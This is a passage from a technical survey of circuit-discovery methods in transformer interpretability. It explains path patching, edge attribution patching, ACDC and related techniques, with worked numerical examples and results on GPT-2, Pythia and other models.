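| input → *f*₀ → *f*₁ → output | (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 |
| input → *f*₁ → output | (2 + 0)² + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5 |
| input → *f*₀ → output | 3² + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 |
| input → output | 3² + 2 + 0 = 11 | 1 |

Ordinary patching of the node *f*₀ noises both paths that run through it. The output becomes (0 + 1)² + 0 + 1 = 2, so the total effect is 10. Path patching splits this into 2 for the direct path and 8 for the path through *f*₁. These two effects add up to exactly 10, but the effects of all four paths add up to 16 instead of 12, because squaring makes some of them interact.

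When a test noises several paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same corrupted prompt for all of them. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs. With one corrupted prompt, the average is the value the model would produce on that prompt. If each component's output came from a different prompt, the average would blend unrelated values, and later layers may never have received such a blend. Using one prompt also keeps the result the same whether the experimenter treats a component as a single node or as several parts that add up to it.

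### A node that needs two values at once

In causal theory, the effect carried by a chosen set of paths is a path-specific effect. Pearl defined it for a case in which no variable can be held constant. A cause *x* affects *z*, both *x* and *z* affect *w*, and both *z* and *w* affect the outcome *y*. The aim is to measure only the effect that travels from *x* to *z* to *w* to *y*. Both *z* and *w* have to change for this effect to occur, so fixing either one would remove it. Instead, Pearl fixes some of the inputs to each equation:

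*z* = *f*(*x*), *w* = *g*(*z*, *x*′), *y* = *h*(*z*′, *w*)

Here *x*′ is the reference value of the cause, and *z*′ is the value that *z* takes under *x*′. The equation for *w* uses the new *z*, while the equation for *y* uses the old one. The node *A* in the two-layer network also takes two values when only the path through *f*₀ and *f*₁ is corrupted, since *f*₁ receives *A* = 1 but the output receives *A* = 3.

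Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved when experiments on a population can reveal such an effect. They cannot if there is a recanting witness, a node other than the cause itself that meets three conditions:

- The cause reaches the node along a path that the effect includes.
- The node reaches the outcome along a path that the effect includes.
- The node also reaches the outcome along a path that the effect leaves out.

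If no such node exists and the variables have no hidden common causes, experiments are enough.

One of their examples concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. No experiment can answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, and it would need its value with AZT on the direct path and its value without AZT on the path through antibiotics. An experiment can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

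The proof uses two populations that no experiment can tell apart. In each, there are three equally common types of patient, and the table shows whether they have a symptom (1) or not (0) without and with a treatment:

| Patient type | Population 1: without, with | Population 2: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both populations, two thirds of patients have the symptom without treatment and one third have it with treatment. But the treatment changes whether a patient has the symptom for every patient in population 1 and for only a third of patients in population 2. A trial measures the two fractions, but the path-specific effect depends on which values occur together in the same patient.

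Statisticians therefore use substitutes, such as the recanting twin, which replaces one of the node's two values with a random draw from other, similar people. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared this substitute with the true effects in 320 simulated settings, all nonlinear and with effects that differ in direction between individuals. The two disagreed about the sign of an effect in 5–43% of cases and about the ranking of paths in 15–56%. Much depended on how the node's two values were correlated within individuals, which data cannot show.

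In a transformer, both values come from the two stored runs, and path patching gives each later component the value its path requires. The patched run then combines activations that do not occur together on either prompt.

### Tracing the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. Each corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, and they averaged over more than 200 pairs. After finding one group of heads, they used it as the receiver for the next search.

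| Receiver | Position | Senders with the clearest effects | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| logits | last token | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 (positive) | Name Mover |
| logits | last token | 10.7, 11.10 (negative) | Negative Name Mover |
| queries of the Name Mover Heads | last token | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-Inhibition |
| values of the S-Inhibition Heads | second "John" | two heads of each group | Duplicate Token and Induction |
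| keys of the Induction Heads | token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous Token |

The search for heads that affect the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads added one more Duplicate Token Head and two more Induction Heads, all with less distinct attention patterns.

The first search corrects the misleading noising scores of heads 9.9 and 9.6. When the other heads are frozen and cannot compensate, corrupting either head causes one of the three largest drops in the logit difference. But this search alone would miss the S-Inhibition Heads, since they act by changing the queries of other heads.

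Path patching also showed what the S-Inhibition Heads do to the Name Mover Heads. When Wang and colleagues corrupted the paths from all four S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads' queries, the Name Mover Heads paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Ordinary patching with specially built prompts then separated two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads' output. One encodes where the first "John" is and the other which name it is. A simple formula fits the resulting logit differences with an average error of 7% of the normal value:

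logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

The position signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed. The name signal can also be 0, when it refers to an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

Each stage of such a search depends on the receivers chosen earlier. Wang and colleagues looked only at the queries of the Name Mover Heads, arguing that the heads' values just copy names and that the keys at "Mary" probably contain little information about the task. These assumptions are reasonable, but any head that acts through those keys or values would be missing from the circuit.

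In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the search in GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of heads. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, the one in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, helps the model because it lowers the score of the repeated name.

They then traced a second task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for the indirect object task. The main difference was that three heads at the last token collected information about the object in question, instead of sending the copying heads information about which word to avoid. To test the traced circuits further than path scores alone could, Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads from attending to the question. Accuracy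 fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what a random choice among three colours would give. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%. In another test, they adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect object task, and accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7%.

### Testing a set of paths for induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test an existing explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, these heads help the model predict "athan". In the simplest account, due to Elhage and colleagues, a previous token head in an early layer marks "athan" as the token that followed "N". At the second "N", an induction head uses that mark to find "athan" and copy it.

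The model was a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Head 0.0 was the previous token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. The researchers chose a set of paths into the induction heads that the explanation treats as important, and noised all the others with a random text. They measured how far the loss on each token (the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next token) moved from its original value, and compared this with the result of noising every path through the two heads:

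share explained = 1 − (change from noising the unimportant paths) / (change from noising every path)

Noising every path through the two heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. The researchers then added paths to the important set in stages:

| Paths treated as important | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Simplest account: queries and values read their own token through the skip connection, and keys read only head 0.0 | 28.2% |
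| Also paths through first-layer heads that read the token at their own position | 48.6% |
| Also paths that let the heads match up to three preceding tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let the keys of head 1.5 read the token they stand for | 73.5% |

The simplest account clearly fails, although each of its parts looks better on its own. Noising only the value paths it omits gives a share of 64.1%. Doing the same for queries gives 48.7%, and for keys about 53%.

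The researchers made the last addition after looking at tokens on which the partly noised model did worse. Many were names that had occurred before. They proposed that head 1.5 also makes the model more likely to predict earlier tokens again, whatever precedes them. In one text, "Newport Folk" appeared first and "Newport Jazz" later. The original model wrongly predicted "Folk" again, while the noised model, which was worse at induction, did better on "Jazz". The rise of 18.3 points after the last addition is good evidence that the keys of head 1.5 use the token itself, but weaker evidence for the proposed reason, because the added paths could serve other purposes.

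A higher share is informative only relative to the number of paths, since treating every path as important explains 100% by definition. A high share also does not mean the set is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any majority explains the whole output even though the other components also vote.

### A mediator or an adjustment

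Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for distinguishing two arrangements that look alike when components are patched one at a time. Component A may act on the output through B, which makes B a mediator. Or A may act on the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Here is an invented example of each, in which A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and all components are attention heads:

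| | Mediation | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Output | B + D, both copies of A | A + B, where B is a copy of A |
| Clean output | 2 | 2 |
| Change after noising A | −2 | −2 |
| Change after noising B | −1 | −1 |
| Change along the path from A to B to the output | −1 | −1 |
| Change along the direct path from A to the output | 0 | −1 |

Only the last row distinguishes them. If B were an MLP, the experimenter would have to freeze it too. Otherwise the direct path would include B, and the result for mediation would also be −1.

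Path patching does not distinguish a backup from an eraser, because the two examples in the previous section give the same effects along both paths.

Path patching can also show where a model uses a word. In the invented "Nobel Peace" circuit, noising the embedding of "Peace" breaks the completion but doesn't show whether the attention head or the later neuron uses the word. Noising the path to each component separately shows which one does. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the number of paths to patch depends on whether one is denoising or noising. In the corrupted run, restoring the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough. When everything else is noised instead, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean. Denoising therefore requires knowing only a cross-section of the circuit, while noising everything else requires knowing the whole circuit.

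### Variants that leave other components free

Some recent studies skip the freezing. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied how five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters choose premises and rules when they reason step by step. They corrupted the sender in a clean run, let every other component respond, recorded the receiver's output, and put that output into a second clean run. This procedure corresponds to the bottom row of the table in the example with the MLP and the copying head, where the receiver's input changes by 3.

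The unfrozen version measures how much of the sender's influence passes through the receiver by any route, but it does not show that the two heads are directly connected. If head A affects head B only through head C, the frozen version gives zero for A and B, while the unfrozen version can give a large effect. If C instead cancels what A writes, the two routes into B offset each other, so the frozen version can give a large effect while the unfrozen version gives little or none. Nguyen and colleagues say readers should treat the arrows in their diagrams as causal dependencies, not as verified direct connections.

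The score is also limited by the receiver's own influence on the output. A head that barely affects the answer can't get a high score as a receiver, however strongly it depends on the sender. A list of the ten strongest pairs will therefore favour influential receivers. Comparing each score with the effect of noising the receiver completely would help to separate the strength of the connection from the receiver's influence on the output.

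The choice of candidate heads may matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested only pairs of heads that had scored highly when denoised one at a time. This selection might have excluded heads that denoising misses, as it misses head 8.6 in GPT-2 small.

*The Key Handoff* (2026) uses another variant on hybrid models, which combine a few attention layers with layers of other types. An earlier intervention changes the information the model looks up. The experimenters store the output of every head in the attention layer that performs the lookup, then insert only the changes in selected heads into the unmodified run. In Nemotron-H, eight heads carried most of the effect, while the other 24 together carried about 0.2 logits. The comparison is fairly strong because the experimenters chose the heads using separate examples.

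In Nemotron-3 Nano, part of the effect bypassed the lookup heads in layer 33. The skip connection can carry the changed information past that layer to another attention layer, layer 42, which reads it again. Testing the paths through one layer's heads is therefore not enough to account for the whole effect, even in a model with few attention layers.

### The number of runs and the number of paths

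For one set of receivers, Wang and colleagues' procedure requires two stored runs plus two runs per sender. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as senders therefore takes at most 290 runs per pair of prompts, or 58,000 for 200 pairs. Paths to the logits need only one run per sender, for a total of 146 per pair.

Testing every pair of heads takes more computation. A single frozen run per sender can record the inputs of all later heads, but each receiver needs its own final run. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and testing queries, keys and values separately takes 28,512 final runs per pair of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and more than half a million such pairs. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied this model among others, therefore selected candidates first.

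The number of complete paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or take the skip connection past them, and then either pass through the MLP or skip it. Even without counting different token positions, that makes 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26¹² (about 95 quadrillion) paths through the 12 layers, which is too many to test individually.

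Testing one hypothesis about many paths takes much less computation. Since all the noised paths use the same corrupted prompt, the computer can calculate each repeated term once and reuse it. Researchers can also treat all the paths through a head as a group. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for prompts like "The organization estimates that 25-", where GPT-2 small tends to continue with a larger number. They noised the paths through all but 8 of the 144 heads, and the remaining paths still explained 98.0% of the effect. Grouping makes the test practical, but it doesn't show which later components each of the eight heads acts through.

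## Edge-level interventions and automated search

GPT-2 small has quadrillions of complete paths but only about 32,000 edges, even when the query, key and value inputs of each head count as separate receivers. A computer can test that many edges one at a time, so most automated searches for circuits score edges. An edge score, however, mixes the effects of all the paths that use the edge.

### Patching a single edge

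An edge patch changes a sender's output only where one receiver reads it, as path patching does when the experimenter freezes the MLPs too. Let *o* and *o*′ be the sender's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs. The experimenter gives the receiver

patched input = clean input + (*o*′ − *o*)

while every other component still receives *o*. The receiver then computes a new output, and everything after it responds. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of the edge as the model's score in this run minus its score in the clean run.

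In an invented example, the sender *a* is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The receiver computes *b* = 2*a*, a later component computes *c* = *a* + *b*, and the output is *a* + *b* + *c*, which is 6 in the clean run.

| Patch | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Node *a* | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −6 |
| Edge from *a* to *b* | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | −4 |
| Path from *a* through *b* to the output | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | −2 |
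| Path from *a* through *b* and *c* to the output | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | −2 |

The edge patch changes *b* for every later component that reads it, so its effect covers both paths that leave *b*. Patching the node also changes what *c* and the output receive directly from *a*. The edge patch's effect also combines the paths leading into the sender, because *o*′ contains every change that reached the sender by any route.

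Patching an edge leaves more paths around the patch than patching the whole sender node, because the sender's clean output still reaches all the other receivers. An edge patch can therefore miss information that patching the node would reveal.

### Pruning edges by repeated patching

The best-known search by direct patching is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built to replace the manual search for connections. It works as follows:

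1. Start with the full graph and store all activations from the corrupted run.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
4. Measure how far the predictions of this reduced graph are from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
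5. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found, and these covered all five component types in the manual circuit. But the results depended heavily on the settings. On two Tracr programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, yet it recovered the exact circuit at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. On the indirect object task, it did worse with the logit difference as the metric than with the KL divergence.

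The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the circuit it finds, because it tests each edge in a graph that earlier removals have changed. If either of two edges is enough for the task, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that order affected the result in one of their experiments. A single ACDC circuit is therefore poor evidence that the missing edges carry no information.

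### Estimating all edges from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP):

score of edge = (*o*′ − *o*) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input)

The gradient is the change in the measure per unit change in the receiver's input, for very small changes, with everything after the receiver responding. One backward pass through the clean run computes it for every receiver. The search takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, followed by one dot product per edge. The experimenter then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps as many as desired.

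EAP's estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly. In the two-layer network used earlier to explain path patching, the receiver squares its input. The input is 3 in the clean run, and the sender contributes 2 of it. Corrupting the edge removes the sender's contribution, so the squared value falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The slope of the square at 3 is 6, so EAP estimates the change as 6 × (−2) = −12.

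Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. EAP still matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so agreement with a manual circuit doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges, which worked better than EAP alone.

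EAP also fails completely if the measure is the KL divergence from the clean predictions. In the clean run this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero.

A later version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give its formula next to that of EAP. The only change is that the gradient is now an average over several points on a straight line between the embeddings of the corrupted prompt and those of the clean prompt:

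score of edge = (*o*′ − *o*) · (average gradient along the line)

In the squaring example, the receiver's input moves from 0 to 3, so the average slope is 3 and the estimate is −6. This is smaller in magnitude than −12, but it still doesn't match the noising effect. Noising the edge changes the squared value by 8 and denoising it changes the value by 4, so the size of the EAP-IG estimate is halfway between them. This happens because the whole prompt moves along the line, so the bypass changes together with the sender. For a square, the average then includes exactly half of the interaction. An EAP-IG score is therefore best read as a value between the noising and denoising effects.

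The averaging helps in practice. On subject–verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that EAP circuits of about 250 edges performed poorly, while EAP-IG and true patching did well at the same size. EAP probably did worse because it missed a crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, since most points on the line are away from the minimum. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) warns that this measure penalizes every shift in probability equally, so a search may omit components that work against the right answer.

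### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

False positives are easy to correct, because an experimenter can check the highest-scoring sites by patching them. Important sites with scores near zero are a bigger problem, since nobody will check them. Kramár and colleagues looked for such sites in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using attribution patching (AtP), the single-site version of EAP.

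Many of the missed sites were queries and keys of heads with saturated attention. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is an S-shaped function of its attention score, almost flat when the weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose the clean weight is 0.998 and the corrupted key lowers the score by 6, reducing the weight to 0.5. The slope at the clean value is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.015, while the actual fall is 0.498.

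Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP\*, avoids this by computing the softmax exactly. It recomputes the attention weights with one query or key corrupted and the others clean, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

AtP also misses sites whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, which can happen when later components compensate for a change. For example, if the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero.

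For these cases AtP\* adds a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, which amounts to holding the layer at its clean value. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0 and blocking any other gives zero. The final score of 1/11, or about 0.09, is a poor estimate of 0.2, but it keeps the site from dropping to the bottom of the ranking.

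In Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention sites came from computing the softmax exactly. GradDrop recovered three neurons that had been scored too low. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have another cause, perhaps indirect routes that cancel each other. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often depends on the prompt.

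For edges, they recommend keeping the exact softmax, adding a similar correction for MLPs, and omitting GradDrop. They argue that scoring each edge out of a receiver separately already shows opposing routes. But the score of the edge into that receiver still sums the effects of those routes, so a search that removes low-scoring edges could delete it even though the edges further on have large scores.

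*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes another case in which the gradient almost vanishes. Let *s*ⱼ be the attention weight on position *j*, and *g*ⱼ the effect on the output of raising that weight alone. Raising the attention score of *j* takes weight from all the others, so the gradient is

*s*ⱼ × sum over the other positions *k* of *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

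If the head attends to several positions that hold the same information, the differences are close to zero even when the output depends heavily on that information. Computing the softmax exactly does not correct this, because patching one key really does have little effect when attention can move to another copy. The estimate of that effect is accurate, but the effect is a poor measure of the information's importance.

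The same applies to AtP\* in general, since it estimates the effect of noising, which understates the importance of heads with backups. On the indirect object task, AtP\* was notably worse at estimating denoising effects, and Kramár and colleagues could not explain why.

More recent tests show that the accuracy of gradient estimates varies greatly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads on the indirect object task. It missed head 4.11, whose effect it underestimated by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of 7th. A correction that uses second derivatives moved the head up to 12th and recovered all 20. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. It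 is therefore necessary to check a sample of sites by real patching in each new model.

### One score for every token position

Most edge searches give each edge a single score for the whole prompt. If an edge raises the logit difference by 3 at one token position and lowers it by 3 at another, its score is zero. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much such cancellation changes the ranking of edges for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They computed EAP scores at each position and ranked the edges twice, once by the sum of the scores, which lets opposite signs cancel, and once by the sum of their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings by a single method on different subsets of the data.

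A drawback of adding absolute values is that an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank an edge with one large effect. When Haklay and colleagues replaced the sum with each edge's largest score at any position, 17.5% of the edges in the top 1% changed, compared with 3.6% between data subsets.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It uses the EAP formula for connections within a position. For attention between positions, PEAP patches one query, key or value, computes the head's new output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. This avoids the saturation problem in much the same way as AtP\*.

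Prompts of different lengths need a further step, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, and treat each span as one position. A language model can choose and label the spans. When its input also showed which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits performed about as well as those based on human labels. The method requires all prompts to contain the same spans in the same order. It also adds signed scores within each span and then averages them over prompts, so positive and negative scores can still partly cancel.

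On the greater-than task, PEAP found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as position-blind circuits, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted, since each edge in a position-blind circuit counts once for every position. PEAP's circuits were also smaller at equal performance on the indirect object task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.

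Cancellation was milder in a task where the model must continue a repeated sequence of tokens. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, computed EAP-IG scores for each edge and position in five Pythia models. Summing the signed scores over positions cancelled 7–13% of their total absolute value. This figure can't be compared with the 17.1% above, which is based on changes in a list of top edges. The task also allows less cancellation, because 64–74% of the total absolute score was at the position where the model makes its prediction, whereas the computation in the indirect object task is spread over several positions.

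### Scoring whole paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, avoid mixing paths by following a change along one path only. IPE stands for Isolating Path Effects. For a path through components *a*, *b* and *c*, let *f* be the function each component computes and *x* its clean input. The change that each component passes on is

Δ*a* = *f*ₐ(corrupted input) − *f*ₐ(clean input)

Δ*b* = *f*_b(*x*_b + Δ*a*) − *f*_b(*x*_b)

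Δ*c* = *f*_c(*x*_c + Δ*b*) − *f*_c(*x*_c)

This procedure adds only Δ*c* to the final residual stream. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c* at the start of this section, it would give −2 for each of the two paths through *b*, whereas the edge score is −4 for both together.

There are too many paths to test them all, so IPE starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never has a larger effect than the shorter one it extends. The assumption can fail when two inputs to a component change its output in opposite directions. The component's total change may then be small enough for the search to stop, even though each of the two longer paths has a large effect.

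Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, isolate paths by splitting up the MLPs. An MLP is nonlinear, so its response to the sum of an attention output and the stream is not the sum of its separate responses. They add a compensation term for the difference:

mlp(attention + stream) = mlp(attention) + mlp(stream) + compensation

For a component that squares the sum of its inputs, with inputs 2 and 1, this gives 9 = 4 + 1 + 4, where the last 4 is the compensation term. The split is exact only because that term includes everything that depends on both inputs at once. The paths run only through the other terms, so no path includes this joint effect, which is 4 of the 9 units here.

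Chen and colleagues next run ACDC on small groups of prompts. They keep the paths that often appear for the original text but not for altered texts that lack the skill under study, such as continuing a repeated sequence. They therefore score a path by how often it appears, not by how much it changes the output. Removing a skill's 325 to 622 paths from GPT-2 small's circuits changed the predicted token in almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This shows that the selected paths matter together, but many random paths may be unimportant, so the comparison is easy to pass.

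### How well searches recover known circuits

On the indirect object task, IPE found 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Finding the right components is not enough for a working circuit. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the manual circuit's components reproduced none of the model's performance on this task.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), introduced in 2025, tests circuits by their behaviour instead. The table gives Brunello and colleagues' figures for how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, where 0 is best. All methods except random selection use activations from an altered prompt.

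| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| IPE | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

IPE does well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen-2.5, where Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges. The benchmark also requires edge scores, so they had to sum the scores of all paths through each edge, which discards the separation between paths that IPE was designed to provide. More surprisingly, exact edge patching does much worse than its gradient estimates in Qwen-2.5, so measuring each edge's effect exactly is evidently not enough to choose a good set of edges. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also cautions that accurate estimates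 of single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

How a study runs a circuit can matter more than how it searches for one. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the search selected at least one of them. In the experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit tested this way may perform well because of edges that the search rejected.

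They also found that there may be no single set of edges to recover. Using ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits for the repeated-sequence task, varying how common the tokens were in the training data. Even when the tokens were equally common, two searches in Pythia-1.4B had on average only 32% of their combined attention edges in common. Yet circuits found with one set of tokens worked well on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A search that misses half the edges of a published circuit has therefore not necessarily failed, because the model may have other routes that serve the same function.

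Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared search methods at a fixed circuit size in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They ran each method with 30 random seeds and measured how often the circuit answered new prompts correctly. They counted an answer as correct if it was a valid year, for the greater-than task, or if it matched the full model's answer, for the other tasks. InterpBench provides models that have built-in circuits. Edge-SP, the last method in the table, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

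| Task | Known circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| InterpBench model 113 | 99.9% | 59.1% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| InterpBench model 97 | 100% | 25.8% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |

EAP-IG is clearly more reliable than plain EAP on these tasks. The published circuit for Python documentation matches the model only about a third of the time, so agreement with that circuit is a poor test of any method.

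Geng and colleagues then tested whether the usual score, the KL divergence from the full model on separate prompts, identifies the better of two circuits found by the same method. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with the lower divergence gave worse answers in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss in these cases was only 0.9–2.0 percentage points. Some disagreement is expected, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged.

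To find out why the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one, Geng and colleagues examined 100 such cases, including some that used average activations or zeros as replacements. They restored the clean values of some edges outside both circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and it also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough, typically 17 edges into a single component. A circuit's score can therefore depend on a few edges that the circuit leaves out. Because Geng and colleagues searched for restorations that would have this effect, the result does not show how often the excluded edges are the main cause of a wrong ranking.

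## Why the effects of single paths do not add up

Path patching isolates the change that travels along one path, but the other paths still determine how much that change affects the output. Suppose either of two paths, A and B, is enough to produce the output, as in the OR circuit described earlier. Noising one path changes nothing, but noising both destroys the output. Noising one path at a time cannot reveal that the output depends on them, however precisely the experimenter isolates each path.

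The table compares this case with two others. In all three, the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Fall in output after noising | Either route is enough | The output needs both | Each route supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction (joint fall minus both separate falls) | +1 | −1 | 0 |

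A positive interaction here means each route's effect is larger when the other route is corrupted. The single-site interaction discussed earlier has the opposite sign in these cases because it measures how much larger a site's effect is when its bypass is clean.

### Counting the interactions

Let *J* be the fall in the logit difference when an experimenter noises a group of components together. With three components, there is one interaction for each pair and another for the trio:

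*J*(A, B, C) = *J*(A) + *J*(B) + *J*(C) + *I*(A, B) + *I*(A, C) + *I*(B, C) + *I*(A, B, C)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version. The joint effect of any group is the sum of its members' single effects plus one interaction for every subgroup of two or more. The interaction of a group *T* is

*I*(*T*) = sum over all subgroups *R* of *T* of (−1)^(|*T*| − |*R*|) × *J*(*R*)

where |*T*| is the number of components in *T*. For a pair this gives *J*(A, B) − *J*(A) − *J*(B), as in the table. The proof is bookkeeping: in the sum of all the terms, every *J*(*R*) cancels except that of the full group. Nothing in it depends on transformers, so the same identity holds for edges and complete paths.

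A group of *n* components has *n* single effects, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pair interactions and 2ⁿ − 1 terms in total. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have 325 pairs and about 67 million terms. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs, and the total number of terms has 44 digits. Measuring every term takes a separate run for each subset of the components.

Testing only pairs takes fewer runs but can miss the effect entirely. If any one of three components is enough to preserve the result, noising one or two of them does nothing, so every pair interaction is 0 and the trio's interaction is 1. In a majority vote among three components, noising any two changes the result, so each pair has an interaction of +1. These add up to 3, but noising all three has a total effect of only 1, so the trio's interaction is 1 − 3 = −2.

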